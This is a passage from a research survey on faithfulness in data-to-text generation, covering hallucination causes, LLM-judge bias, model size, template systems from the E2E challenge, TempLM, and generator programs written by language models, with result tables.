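One input gave the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the part, and the version with extra training named Colin Hanks. The human-written sentence names Alma Jodorowsky. Merimi and colleagues had kept only the highlighted cells, so the input lacked the actor's name, as it did for *Pizza Bagel*. The examples in the prompt probably had the same gap. If so, LLaDA would have learned from them, as models do from the WikiBio pairs, to include a name even when the table has none.

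The study is small, with only 30 outputs per model checked by hand, and none of the models is close to the current leaders. It does show that a system can learn to sound more like the human sentences while becoming less faithful to the data. In that sample, 47% of LLaDA's sentences were faithful before the extra training and 27% were faithful after it.

### Input that contradicts what a model knows

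Another suspected cause is that a model's own knowledge overrides the record. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient whose table lists pneumonia and treatment with antibiotics. A model might write "amoxicillin", a common antibiotic for pneumonia, even though the table doesn't specify which antibiotic the patient received.

One remedy deliberately lets a model's prior knowledge interfere with the table to create training examples. A model with access to the table writes a sentence, but a second model without access occasionally supplies a word. The result is fluent but partly unfaithful, and further training teaches the first model to prefer the human-written sentence. This improved automatic faithfulness scores by up to 14% over existing methods. The improvement is consistent with the explanation that models hallucinate when their knowledge overrides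 the input, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A more direct test is to give a model data that should contradict what it learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) started with true triples about Czech and Slovak places, people and events. They made counterfactual versions by replacing entities with other real ones of the same type, such as one date with another, and fictional versions with invented entities. Nine models turned the triples into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt required them to use only the information given and preserve every date and number.

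Some of the results are what the theory predicts. When the triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Code that copied the date into a slot would have written 2013. The model also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because that was before he was born. Both responses are unfaithful to the triples, although the first is factually accurate.

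But such cases had little effect on the averages. The researchers had another language model, Kimi K3, rate each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. For facts with all three versions, the average was 4.49 for true triples, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, however implausible, made almost no difference.

One objection is that a model can't recognize a false statement about an obscure village if it has never learned the truth. Even the best model correctly sorted only 54% of the inputs into true, counterfactual and fictional, where chance is about 33%. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the results by how each model had classified the input. The large models averaged 4.94 for inputs they classified as true and 4.92 for those they classified as counterfactual. Only the small models showed a clear drop,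 from 3.88 to 3.44. For large models, then, conflicts between the input and what the model has learned seem to cause occasional errors like the one about White Mountain, but not many.

### The judge's own bias

The study would have supported the opposite conclusion if DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview had been the judge. DeepSeek's ratings of the same texts gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, between three and four times as large as the penalty from Kimi's ratings. Kochelka and colleagues trusted Kimi more because its ratings were closer to people's. On 108 texts not used to develop the judge's instructions, Kimi's rating exactly matched the human rating 71% of the time, and DeepSeek's did 48% of the time.

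Kimi's ratings are biased too. On the texts that people had rated, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true inputs but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point difference is much larger than the penalty found in Kimi's ratings, so the judge's bias could explain some or all of the remaining penalty.

A natural explanation is that judges mark down statements that contradict their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with that knowledge, although its experiments cover only question answering. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that GPT-4o also leaned towards its own knowledge when it disagreed with human annotators. Their results for the newer GPT-5.2 suggest that this problem may be worse in stronger models.

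Kochelka and colleagues found less support for this explanation in their own judges. Neither judge could reliably identify counterfactual sentences, and neither scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual lower than people did. When the researchers told DeepSeek which kind of input it was rating, its scores rose but agreed less with the human scores. The reason for DeepSeek's larger penalty remains unclear. Judges for this kind of test therefore need to be compared with people on true and false inputs separately, because good overall agreement can hide a bias in the judge that looks like a fault in the generator.

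### Model size and faithfulness

The size of the model made a much larger difference than the truth of the input. These are Kimi's average faithfulness ratings:

| Models | All texts from true triples | All texts from counterfactual triples | English | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2 models) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium (4 models) | 4.78 | 4.73 | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small (3 models) | 3.80 | 3.73 | 4.70 | 1.43 |

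The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.90 and 4.96 over all their texts. Much of the gap between large and small models comes from Upper Sorbian, in which the small models often failed to write a sentence. In English, the gap is only 0.27 points.

The title of an earlier paper seems to contradict this. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, studied 19 older models with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. But "exponentially" refers to the shape of the curve, which mostly falls. They fitted this formula to the results:

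> inconsistency = D + C × e^(βx)

Here x is the model's size, D is the level at which the curve flattens out, and C sets how far above D it starts. The rate β was usually between −1.8 and −0.6. With x in billions of parameters and a β of −1, a model with 3 billion parameters has about 5% of the avoidable inconsistency left, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Mahapatra and colleagues found that the improvement levelled off at around 3 to 4 billion parameters.

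The two studies broadly agree that larger models are more faithful, but their scores are not comparable. Mahapatra and colleagues trained each model on example texts from each dataset and measured consistency with four automatic metrics, without human checks. Kochelka and colleagues gave newer models only a prompt and checked their judge against human judgments.

In the older study, however, larger models were more inconsistent on two narrow datasets, one about restaurants and the other about video games, when the program searched for the most probable text instead of choosing words partly at random. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that this method may reinforce errors in the training texts, or that the larger models fitted these datasets too closely. Kochelka and colleagues also had their models pick the most probable word each time, but the large ones were still the most faithful. Those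 models had not trained on the example texts of a single dataset, so they had less chance to pick up its mistakes.

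## Restaurant descriptions from hand-written templates and from neural networks

Restaurant listings have a common set of fields, unlike ToTTo's tables, which makes templates practical. In 2017 researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh used such listings for a public competition, the E2E NLG Challenge. E2E NLG stands for "end-to-end natural language generation", in which a system learns from examples to turn data directly into text. The organisers also accepted programs built on templates and rules, and people ranked the systems' output.

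*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes how the competition went. Each record had up to eight fields: name, type of place (such as a pub or coffee shop), food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby place, and whether the restaurant was family-friendly. Online workers wrote about 51,000 descriptions of some 6,000 records, at a standard rate of two cents per description. For a fifth of the collection, they worked from pictures instead of words, because a trial had shown that pictures led to more natural and varied phrasing.

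Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems, and the teams chose 20 of these for human ranking. Twelve were neural networks with the standard design of the time, far smaller than today's language models. Three learned from the examples in other ways, two used hand-written rules, and three used templates. The organisers added their own neural network, TGen, for comparison.

### A template system built in three hours

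Puzikov and Gurevych, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, began with a neural network, which took about a month to develop and several days to tune. According to *E2E NLG Challenge*, they then noticed that many of the example descriptions gave the facts in a similar order. They spent about three hours turning that order into a template with a set of rules. The left column below shows the template, and reading down either of the other columns gives a complete output.

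| Template | The Eagle | The Golden Palace |
|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [familyFriendly] [eatType] | The Eagle is a family-friendly coffee shop | The Golden Palace is a coffee shop |
| which serves [food] food | which serves English food | which serves English food |
| in the [price] price range. | in the moderate price range. | in the high price range. |
| It has a [customerRating] customer rating. | It has a customer rating of 1 out of 5 | It has an average customer rating |
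| It is located in the [area] area, near [near]. | and is located in the riverside area, near Burger King. | and is located in the riverside area. |

The Eagle's record has all eight fields. The Golden Palace's record has no entry for a nearby place or family-friendliness, so the program leaves out the words for both. If the price is missing, the program drops the third row and ends the sentence after "food".

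Some values need different grammar. The template's wording for ratings works for "low", but it would produce "a 1 out of 5 customer rating" for the Eagle, so a rule moves the number to the end. A final clean-up step changes "a" to "an" before "average". When a place is not family-friendly, the program leaves the gap empty and adds "It is not family friendly" as a separate sentence.

Puzikov and Gurevych checked the output for 100 records and found no errors in the template texts. Their network dropped facts 49 times and changed them 4 times. TGen dropped facts 9 times and changed them 4 times, and it also made grammatical errors. One of its descriptions ended with "Its no children feel allowed." The templates' perfect score for grammar is partly circular, because the two researchers wrote them to suit their own idea of good grammar, but the count of dropped facts doesn't depend on their preferences.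 They entered the templates in the competition even though their network had a much higher BLEU score (0.71 against 0.61).

### How people ranked the systems

Online workers compared five descriptions of the same restaurant at a time, each from a different system. When they judged quality, they saw the restaurant's data and considered grammar, fluency and how well the text matched the data. When they judged naturalness, they saw only the text and decided whether a native speaker could have written it.

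The table gives each system's likely range of ranks among the 21 systems. Coverage is the share of texts in which a pattern-matching program found all the facts in the record and no others. The last column gives the number of different words each system used across the 630 test records, excluding restaurant names.

| System | Method | Quality | Naturalness | Coverage | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
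| Slug | Network that checks coverage | 1 | 2–3 | 91% | 74 |
| Darmstadt | Hand-written templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% | 57 |
| DANGNT | Hand-written rules | 3–5 | 5–8 | 88% | 61 |
| TGen | Network that checks coverage | 3–6 | 4–8 | 79% | 83 |
| FORGe1 | Hand-written grammar | 10–14 | 18–19 | 92% | 88 |
| TR2 | Templates taken from example texts | 15–16 | 20–21 | 66% | 399 |
| FORGe3 | Templates taken from example texts | 15–16 | 20–21 | 41% | 124 |
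| Sheff2 | Network without a coverage check | 20–21 | 1 | 5% | 59 |

The Darmstadt templates had the second-highest score for quality, although the organisers consider them tied with twelve other systems. They ranked in the upper middle for naturalness. Sheff2 was first for naturalness and shared last place for quality, because it wrote short, smooth sentences that left out much of the record. The workers who rated naturalness couldn't see the record, so they couldn't mark Sheff2 down for omissions or errors. For a coffee shop rated 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One."

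The templates were also the most repetitive. They used 57 different words, compared with 542 in a set of human descriptions with one text per record. The rankings probably understate this weakness, because a worker who sees one template text beside four texts from other systems can't tell that the templates reuse the same sentences for other restaurants. Puzikov and Gurevych thought repetition would matter in a chatbot but not in a service for looking up facts.

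The perfect coverage score also needs some caution, because the pattern-matching program recognises only the phrasings on its list, and a list can easily cover a small set of templates. Online workers who checked the texts marked 19% of the Darmstadt output as containing added information, the highest share for any system. The organisers did not verify those answers and expected some mistakes, but they do not explain why workers marked the template output so often.

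### Templates taken from example texts

TR2 and FORGe3 used templates that a program made by delexicalising the example descriptions, rather than templates written by hand. The program turned "Green Man is a French restaurant" into "[name] is a [food] restaurant". Most of the networks were also trained on delexicalised texts, but usually only the name and the nearby place were replaced, which people tend to copy word for word. People reword other values more often, and may write "near the river" for the area "riverside".

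Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TempLM*, point out the same problem with ratings, since people may write "3 out of 5" as "3 stars" or "average". Suppose somebody describes the invented Alder House like this:

> Alder House is an Italian restaurant with an average rating.

The program finds "Alder House" and "Italian" but not "3 out of 5", so it produces this template:

> [name] is an [food] restaurant with an average rating.

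For a Chinese restaurant rated 5 out of 5, the template produces "an Chinese restaurant with an average rating". The first "an" should be "a", and the rating is false. The code copied every value correctly, but the template's fixed wording still contains the rating from the old record.

Omissions also carry over, so if a worker left out the price, the template made from that description has no slot for it. The organisers think this kind of noise explains FORGe3's low coverage. Taking templates from human texts gave TR2 by far the largest vocabulary of the template systems, but it also brought in the writers' mistakes.

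### Counting slot errors

Researchers measure such mistakes with the slot error rate:

> slot error rate = (missing slots + added slots + wrong values) / slots in the record

One record from the competition has seven slots. It describes Cotto, a coffee shop with English food, prices under £20 and a low rating, by the riverside near The Portland Arms. One worker's description began, "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre." It also gave the nearby place and the low rating, but it left out the price and got the area wrong, so the slot error rate is 2/7, or about 29%. If the worker had also called Cotto family-friendly, which is not in the record, the rate would have been 3/7, or about 43%. For a whole collection of descriptions, researchers divide the total errors by the total slots. The competition's organisers also counted repeated facts as errors.

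Slot error rate covers only facts that have a slot. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the example of a text that added "with full service", which the pattern-matching program missed because no field describes service. A text with a low slot error rate can therefore still contain inventions such as "family-run" in the Alder House example.

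### Retraining on corrected records

Cotto's description was not unusual. In a sample of 50 records and their descriptions, the organisers found 11 descriptions that left out information and 9 that added some. Some workers invented details, such as a price of £10.50 for a restaurant listed only as cheap.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested how much these mistakes affected the networks. They left the descriptions alone and used a pattern-matching program to change the records. If a description said "city centre", the corrected record said so too, and if it left out the price, the program deleted the price from the record. Before the correction, the training data had a slot error rate of 17.69%. They then trained TGen on four versions of the data and tested it on the original test records:

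| Training data | Missing | Added | Wrong | Slot error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.11% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 4.27% | 66.4 |
| Only additions corrected | 3.04% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 3.09% | 66.2 |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.44% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.53% | 67.0 |
| Fully corrected | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 66.2 |

Nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions, and correcting the omissions in its training data removed most of these errors. The workers who wrote the restaurant descriptions had the facts in front of them but left some out. WikiBio's sentences instead added facts that weren't in its tables, probably because the people who wrote them had never seen the tables.

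TGen normally writes several candidate sentences, and a second network helps it choose one that covers the record. Without this check, its slot error rate fell from 15.94% with the original data to 0.97% with the corrected data. Correcting the data therefore reduced errors more than adding the check, which lowered the rate to 4.27% with the original data. The corrected data helped a network of a different design much less, lowering its rate from 31.5% to 29.4%.

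Accuracy improved with almost no loss of fluency. Dušek and colleagues read 100 outputs from each version of the network. They found 22 omissions and 14 slight disfluencies after training on the original data, and no omissions and 5 disfluencies after training on the fully corrected data. Filtering WikiBio had damaged the sentences by deleting words from them, but Dušek and colleagues changed only the records, so the network still learned from complete sentences.

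### Slots that made football reports more fluent

Slots can also improve fluency, depending on the texts. Van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben (2018), in *Automated learning of templates for data-to-text generation*, trained systems in two ways on four collections of weather and sports texts. The direct systems learned from ordinary data and sentences, while the templated ones learned from delexicalised versions, in which slots replaced specific values, and code filled the slots afterwards. Twenty-four Dutch speakers then rated the sentences on seven-point scales.

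Slots raised the fluency rating of a neural network trained on Dutch football reports from 5.73 to 6.10, the highest in the study, but lowered the rating of one trained on US weather forecasts from 5.50 to 5.00. Across all the collections and methods, slots raised correctness from 3.96 to 4.19 and made no significant difference to fluency.

The likely reason is how varied the texts were. Journalists had written the football reports in many different ways, and replacing the names and times with slots made their sentences more alike and easier to learn from. The weather forecasts, which a computer had probably written, were already uniform. In one football example, the record was about a card for Jurgen Mattheij, but the direct network named another player, Milot Rashica. The templated network wrote a slot for the player's name, and code filled in Mattheij's.

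The code that filled the weather slots was less dependable because it sometimes had to guess. One slot stood for a phrase such as "high near" or "low around", and when several phrases were possible, the code chose one at random, weighted by how common each was in the training texts. The network's BLEU score was about 90 before the slots were filled and 37 afterwards.

The ratings cover only four sentences per combination of collection and method, and the raters agreed poorly. Still, the results indicate that slots can improve accuracy without reducing fluency.

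### Turning a network into templates

TempLM, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Stanford University, produces templates and chooses among them using BART, the small neural network that also appeared in Lango and Dušek's tests. After training on example descriptions, BART writes new ones for many records. A program then delexicalises these instead of the human texts, which works better because BART's wording varies less.

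Some values still remain in the fixed wording, so TempLM tests each template on other records with the same fields:

> score of a template = sum of log P(filled template, given the record)

P is the probability that BART gives to the filled-in text. Suppose TempLM tests two templates on two restaurants, rated 3 and 5 out of 5. One template has a slot for the rating, and the other has "average" in its fixed wording. The template with the slot might have a probability of 0.01 for each restaurant, which gives a score of −4.6 − 4.6 = −9.2. The other might have 0.02 for the first restaurant but only 0.00001 for the second, where "average" is false, which gives −3.9 − 11.5 = −15.4. TempLM keeps the five best templates for each combination of fields. A second network then rewrites any parts that work badly across records.

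To describe a new restaurant, code fills every suitable template and BART picks the most probable result. BART can't change the wording. A person can also read the roughly 500 templates beforehand and remove any that contain a leftover value.

The next table compares TempLM with both BART writing freely and templates taken from human texts. The error counts cover the whole test set and are averaged over three training runs. The count of omissions is probably too high because the checking program fails to recognize some paraphrases.

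| System | Training texts | False or unsupported values | Omissions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1,090 | 6 | 376 | 66.2 |
| TempLM | 1,090 | 0 | 472 | 61.5 |
| Templates from human texts | 1,090 | 47 | 452 | 52.1 |
| BART | 42,000 | 0 | 111 | 67.1 |
| TempLM | 42,000 | 0 | 507 | 57.4 |
| Templates from human texts | 42,000 | 0 | 516 | 58.2 |

With few training texts, TempLM was more faithful than BART and closer to the human descriptions than the older kind of template. With the full collection, BART also made no faithfulness errors, and it omitted much less and had a far higher BLEU score than TempLM. Enough data therefore removed the advantage of templates on familiar restaurants. Zhang and colleagues call the overlap scores a measure of fluency, but they did not ask readers to rate the texts.

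The results were very different for names that were not in the training data. The researchers made up 54 records with such names, including one for a McDonald's in Central Park that serves Thai food near a Subway. BART trained on the small collection produced unfaithful text for 83.3% of the records, and TempLM produced none. For the McDonald's, BART wrote that "Central park is a restaurant". BART had learned which names usually belong to restaurants and which to areas, whereas the code that fills TempLM's templates inserts any name into the slot for its field. The researchers did not repeat this test with BART trained on the full collection, which might have done better.

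Zhang and colleagues also compared TempLM with people. Ten volunteers from a computer science department wrote an average of eleven templates each in 30 minutes, using about 200 examples of biographies of invented writers or spies. TempLM's selection method then picked the best template for each biography, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, measured how close the results were to the reference texts.

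| Templates | Writers | Spies |
|---|---|---|
| One volunteer, on average | 51.3 | 42.2 |
| Five volunteers combined | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| TempLM | 58.8 | 50.8 |

The volunteers typically read only 5 to 20 examples before they got tired, and some missed the less common patterns. The biographies also drew on 78 different fields, compared with eight for the restaurants, so half an hour was not much time. Experienced template writers might have done better. The volunteers might also have scored better if people had judged the results, since the Darmstadt templates had scored poorly on word overlap too before people ranked them near the top for quality. One volunteer wrote templates for single sentences and combined them in different orders, which worked well enough that the researchers hoped to build the idea into TempLM.

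## A text generator programmed by language models

TempLM produced about 500 templates that a person could inspect. Lango and Dušek had language models write an entire generator, a Python program that turns triples into text. The models design, test and repair the program, but the finished program runs without them. They supply only its wording and rules. When the program writes a birth year, it copies the year from the triple, as a hand-written template would.

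Lango and Dušek tested their method mainly on WebNLG, a standard dataset for data-to-text generation. *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planners* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) presented a way of building such datasets and released 21,855 pairs of data and text. Each input has one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Lango and Dušek's method produced 16 programs for WebNLG, one for each subject area, averaging 168 lines.

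### Five roles and a stopping rule

The work is divided among five roles. Each is a language model with its own instructions, and the Evaluator also has a Python interpreter.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Test Engineer | Makes up small sets of triples to use as tests |
| Software Architect | Lists the functions that the program needs and what each should do |
| Software Engineer | Writes the functions one at a time |
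| Evaluator | Runs the program on the tests and marks each text as correct or incorrect |
| Code Analyst | Reads the failures and calls for either a new design or repairs to particular functions |

The Test Engineer receives a list of every relation in the data, with one example triple for each. It writes 50 test inputs at a time until every relation occurs in at least three tests. It also writes a sentence for each input, but only to make the made-up triples more plausible. The process uses no human-written descriptions.

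The Evaluator runs each test with a time limit and counts a crash as a failure. If the program produces a text, Llama 3.3 compares it with the triples. To pass, the text must state every fact, add nothing and read fluently. After five failures the round ends, and the Code Analyst looks for the cause. The process stops when the program passes all its tests or after 25 rounds (10 when GPT-4.1 did the programming). The researchers ran the whole process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests.

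Llama's evaluations therefore determine which rules are kept. If Llama fails to detect an error during testing, that error can appear in every text generated with the faulty rule.

When the researchers replaced the Software Architect with a fixed design by a person, BLEURT, a score that compares meanings, fell from 0.119 to −0.010. Using examples from WebNLG as tests instead of made-up ones lowered it from 0.119 to 0.071.

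### From two triples to a sentence

The models' instructions include an example with two triples: (School of Business, academic staff size, 737) and (School of Business, birth country, Denmark). A typical generated program would handle them roughly like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Group the triples by subject | Both are about the School of Business |
| Add modifiers to the subject | Denmark's School of Business |
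| Turn the group into a clause | Denmark's School of Business has an academic staff size of 737 people |
| Polish the clause into a sentence | Denmark's School of Business has an academic staff size of 737 people. |

The words around the number come from a rule that a language model wrote for the relation "academic staff size". "Birth country" is an odd label for a school, and a clumsy rule could turn it into "School of Business was born in Denmark", which is wrong even though both values are right.

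### A hundred texts checked by specialists

The specialists who checked BART's and Llama's texts also checked those from a GPT-4.1 program and found no hallucinations in them. These are their results for the same 100 inputs:

| System | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on WebNLG texts | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
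| Llama 3.3, working from a prompt | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 2% |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 2% |

Finding no hallucinations in a sample of 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the program hallucinates in a share p of all texts, the probability of finding no case in 100 is (1 − p)^100, which is 37% when p is 1% and just under 5% when p is 3%.

The lead over Llama is also less certain than it looks. If both systems were equally prone to hallucination, all five major cases would still come from the same system about once in 16 times, and all seven minor cases once in 64. The lead over BART is far too large to be due to chance.

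The disfluency figures are too close to rank the three systems. In this sample, the program's accuracy did not make it less fluent, and it left out facts no more often than Llama did.

### True, swapped and invented facts

Lango and Dušek also had Llama 3.3 judge the texts for several complete test sets. Three of these, one factual, one counterfactual and one fictional, came from a 2024 competition run by GEM, a group that organises evaluations of text generators. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with birth years in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. Barack Obama is born in 1961 in the factual set, Lady Gaga is born in 1961 in the counterfactual set, and an invented person called Wonyer Lator is born in 4397 in the fictional set.

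The table gives the share of texts that the judge called grammatical, and the shares in which it found additions or omissions.

| Test set | System | Grammatical | Unsupported additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WebNLG | Program by GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 75.2% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Factual | Program by GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 98.4% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
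| Counterfactual | Program by GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 81.8% | 20.9% | 8.0% |
| Fictional | Program by GPT-4.1 | 73.8% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 93.7% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

The program added facts a third as often as Llama on counterfactual inputs, but slightly more often on factual and fictional ones. This would make sense if Llama's additions came from memory, since a model may have learned a good deal about Lady Gaga but nothing about Wonyer Lator.

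The paper's abstract describes "only slight fluency penalties". That fits the results of the specialists' check and the standard test set, but on the other three sets the program's grammar score is about 20 to 30 points below Llama's. Even the small gap on the standard set is doubtful. BART and all four generated programs got nearly the same grammar scores on the standard and factual sets, while Llama's score rose from 75% on the standard set to 98% on the factual set. It is hard to see how the data alone could raise only one system's score so much.

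As the judge, Llama 3.3 might have favoured its own texts, and also those of the programs, whose output it had approved or rejected during development. Its figures are therefore weaker evidence than the specialists' checks, although they cover many more texts.

No program crashed on WebNLG, but some had trouble with the GEM sets, partly because some dates there were in a different format that they could not handle. For example, a function that splits "1961-08-04" at the hyphens would fail on "4 August 1961", whereas a language model would read either date without difficulty.

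Dates can't explain the whole drop in grammar scores on counterfactual inputs. BART and Llama have no code for splitting dates, but they also scored lower than on the factual set, by 26 and 17 points. Swapped names can make a sentence sound absurd, and the judge may have mistaken some of these sentences for ungrammatical ones.

Human ratings from the GEM competition suggest that rule-based systems handle swapped facts well. RDFpyrealb, an entry made entirely of hand-written rules, was rated on a seven-point scale for adding nothing beyond the input. It scored 5.27 on factual inputs and 5.19 on counterfactual ones, while the score of the best system overall, which used a language model, fell from 5.88 to 5.33. RDFpyrealb's grammar score did not fall, but it was the lowest among the six systems that covered every test set.

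### Smoother wording at the expense of accuracy

One way to improve stiff sentences is to have a language model rewrite them. Another GEM entry, DCU-NLG-Small, did this with a small network that paraphrased the output of a hand-written grammar. Here are the average human ratings for the two systems across all the English test sets:

| System | Fluency | Grammar | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
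| RDFpyrealb, rules only | 4.60 | 4.44 | 5.57 | 5.24 |
| DCU-NLG-Small, rules and paraphrasing | 5.07 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 4.31 |

The paraphrased texts were more fluent but much less accurate. The two systems used different grammars, so paraphrasing may not explain the whole difference. But a network that rewrites a sentence can change the values that code put there. This network had only 0.2 billion parameters, and a larger one might make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to generate the values again.

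The ratings may also understate how accurate the plain rules were. LLM judges ranked RDFpyrealb higher for accuracy than people did, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that people may have marked its accuracy down because its sentences were unnatural.

### Speed, repairs and known relations

Lango and Dušek's programs described the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. BART took about 32 minutes on the same processor and 4 minutes on a graphics card, and Llama took 106 minutes on a graphics card. These times don't include the rounds of programming and testing, which happen only once.

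The programs are also easy to correct. Two professional programmers, one with two years' experience and one with more than ten, studied the GPT-4.1 program. Given 25 texts with one highlighted word each, they always found the line of code that had produced the word, taking 9.6 seconds on average. They then repaired the program for every text in which the specialists had found an omission, almost always within five minutes and without help from an AI model. They found the code understandable, although parts of it did nothing.

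Fixing a neural network is much harder, because no single line of code produces a given word. Dušek and colleagues had to correct the training data and retrain their restaurant network to eliminate its omissions.

The main limitation is that a program can describe only the relations in the data it was built for. It can describe a new school with a new staff size, but a new relation such as "annual budget" needs a new rule. Hand-written programs have the same limitation. When the GEM organisers used newly collected triples from another database, RDFpyrealb's grammar score fell from 4.69 to 4.18 and its score for avoiding additions fell from 5.47 to 5.00. The scores of most systems based on language models fell less.

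A program's quality also depends on which model writes it. On the standard test set, programs by Llama 3.3 added unsupported facts in 4.9% of texts, compared with 4.4% when Llama wrote the texts directly. The programs' texts were also less grammatical (63.5% against 75.2%). Programs by the open model Qwen 3 did about as well as GPT-4.1's by most measures, so the method doesn't require a proprietary model.

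An earlier version by Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) used one language model without separate roles. The model read WebNLG's training examples and wrote a rule, a short piece of code, to reproduce each human text. A fixed program then divided new inputs into known combinations of relations, applied the matching rules and joined the results. The method required human texts, couldn't handle new subject areas and produced more than 113,000 rules. A person could in principle read each rule, but maintaining them all would be very difficult. The newer method covers WebNLG with 16 short programs.

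### Stronger models and unsupported elaboration

Llama 3.3 and BART are old models, and the program's advantage might disappear against newer ones. Kochelka and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage would at least shrink on counterfactual inputs. Their judge, Kimi K3, marked unsupported information in only 0.6% to 0.7% of the texts by the two largest models, regardless of whether the model had classified the input as true, fictional or counterfactual. Llama 3.3's 20.9% is far higher, although Lango and Dušek used different data and a different judge.

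A better prompt might also have helped Llama. Lango and Dušek told it only to write a plain text description of the data. They gave it no examples and did not warn it against adding information.

Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) show in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* how much prompts can matter. When they told GPT-5 mini only to generate text from the data, it wrote "Abel Hernandez is a club for the Uruguay national football team." More detailed instructions removed such errors.

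The researchers then compared four prompted models with two fine-tuned models, which had extra training on examples of the task. The prompted models received three examples with each input. The tests used WebNLG and DART, a larger collection that includes WebNLG, the E2E restaurant data and facts from Wikipedia tables.

Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, checked whether the data supported every fact in each text, whether all names and values were right, and whether the relations were correct. The table gives the results for the 2017 WebNLG test set.

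| Model | Method | Texts with a faithfulness error (DeepSeek) | Texts with a faithfulness error (GLM) | Triples covered (DeepSeek) | Fluency score out of 1 (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | Fine-tuned | 17.5% | 12.1% | 95.6% | 0.943 |
| T5-Gemma2 | Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 16.4% | 95.4% | 0.938 |
| Granite 4.2 | Prompted | 9.7% | 5.3% | 98.9% | 0.949 |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted | 9.2% | 3.4% | 99.2% | 0.961 |
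| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Prompted | 8.5% | 3.5% | 99.1% | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | Prompted | 4.5% | 2.4% | 99.2% | 0.970 |

The judges found fewer errors and omissions in the prompted models' texts, and the results on DART were similar. The difference was larger for longer inputs. According to DeepSeek, T5-large omitted at least one triple in 3% of texts about one or two triples and in 27% of texts about four or more. All the models scored close to the maximum for fluency, and the scores differed more between the two judges than between the systems.

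The fine-tuned models often scored higher on BLEU, as BART had. On this test set, T5-large scored 58.6 and Nemotron 55.5. Prompted models have still improved a lot by this measure, since an earlier study reported only 20.4 for GPT-3.

A human check changes the picture. One researcher annotated the T5-large and Nemotron texts for the same 110 inputs, and another reviewed the disputed cases. They found faithfulness errors in 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's breakdown for T5-large adds up to only 13.)

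All nine of Nemotron's errors were unsupported elaborations, which are plausible details that the data doesn't state. T5-large had only three of these. Its other errors were contradictions and wrong names or values, and DeepSeek caught all of them. But the two judges between them flagged only one of the 12 texts with elaborations. The low error rates for prompted models therefore mainly show that these models rarely contradict their data. Kimi may have missed elaborations in Kochelka and colleagues' texts too.

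Some elaborations are very slight. For the relation "club", a model may write that somebody "plays for" a team. It may turn a "largest city" into a "county seat" or a "language" into an "official language". The judges caught some such cases in the full test set. The prompt's instruction to express relations "in the most natural way" may have encouraged such elaborations.

The human check covers one prompted model and a small sample, and the reviewer could see the judges' explanations while settling disputes. Even so, it suggests that a much newer model than Llama 3.3 still adds unsupported details to about 8% of its texts. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0% that specialists found for the GPT-4.1 program, because the two groups of annotators used different standards. The program probably still has some advantage, though now more in avoiding added details than in avoiding wrong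 values.

A program can also add details that aren't in its data. If its rule for "club" uses the words "plays for", it will describe every member of a club that way, including the coach. But a programmer can find that rule and correct it for all future texts.

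## Basketball reports in which code inserts the numbers

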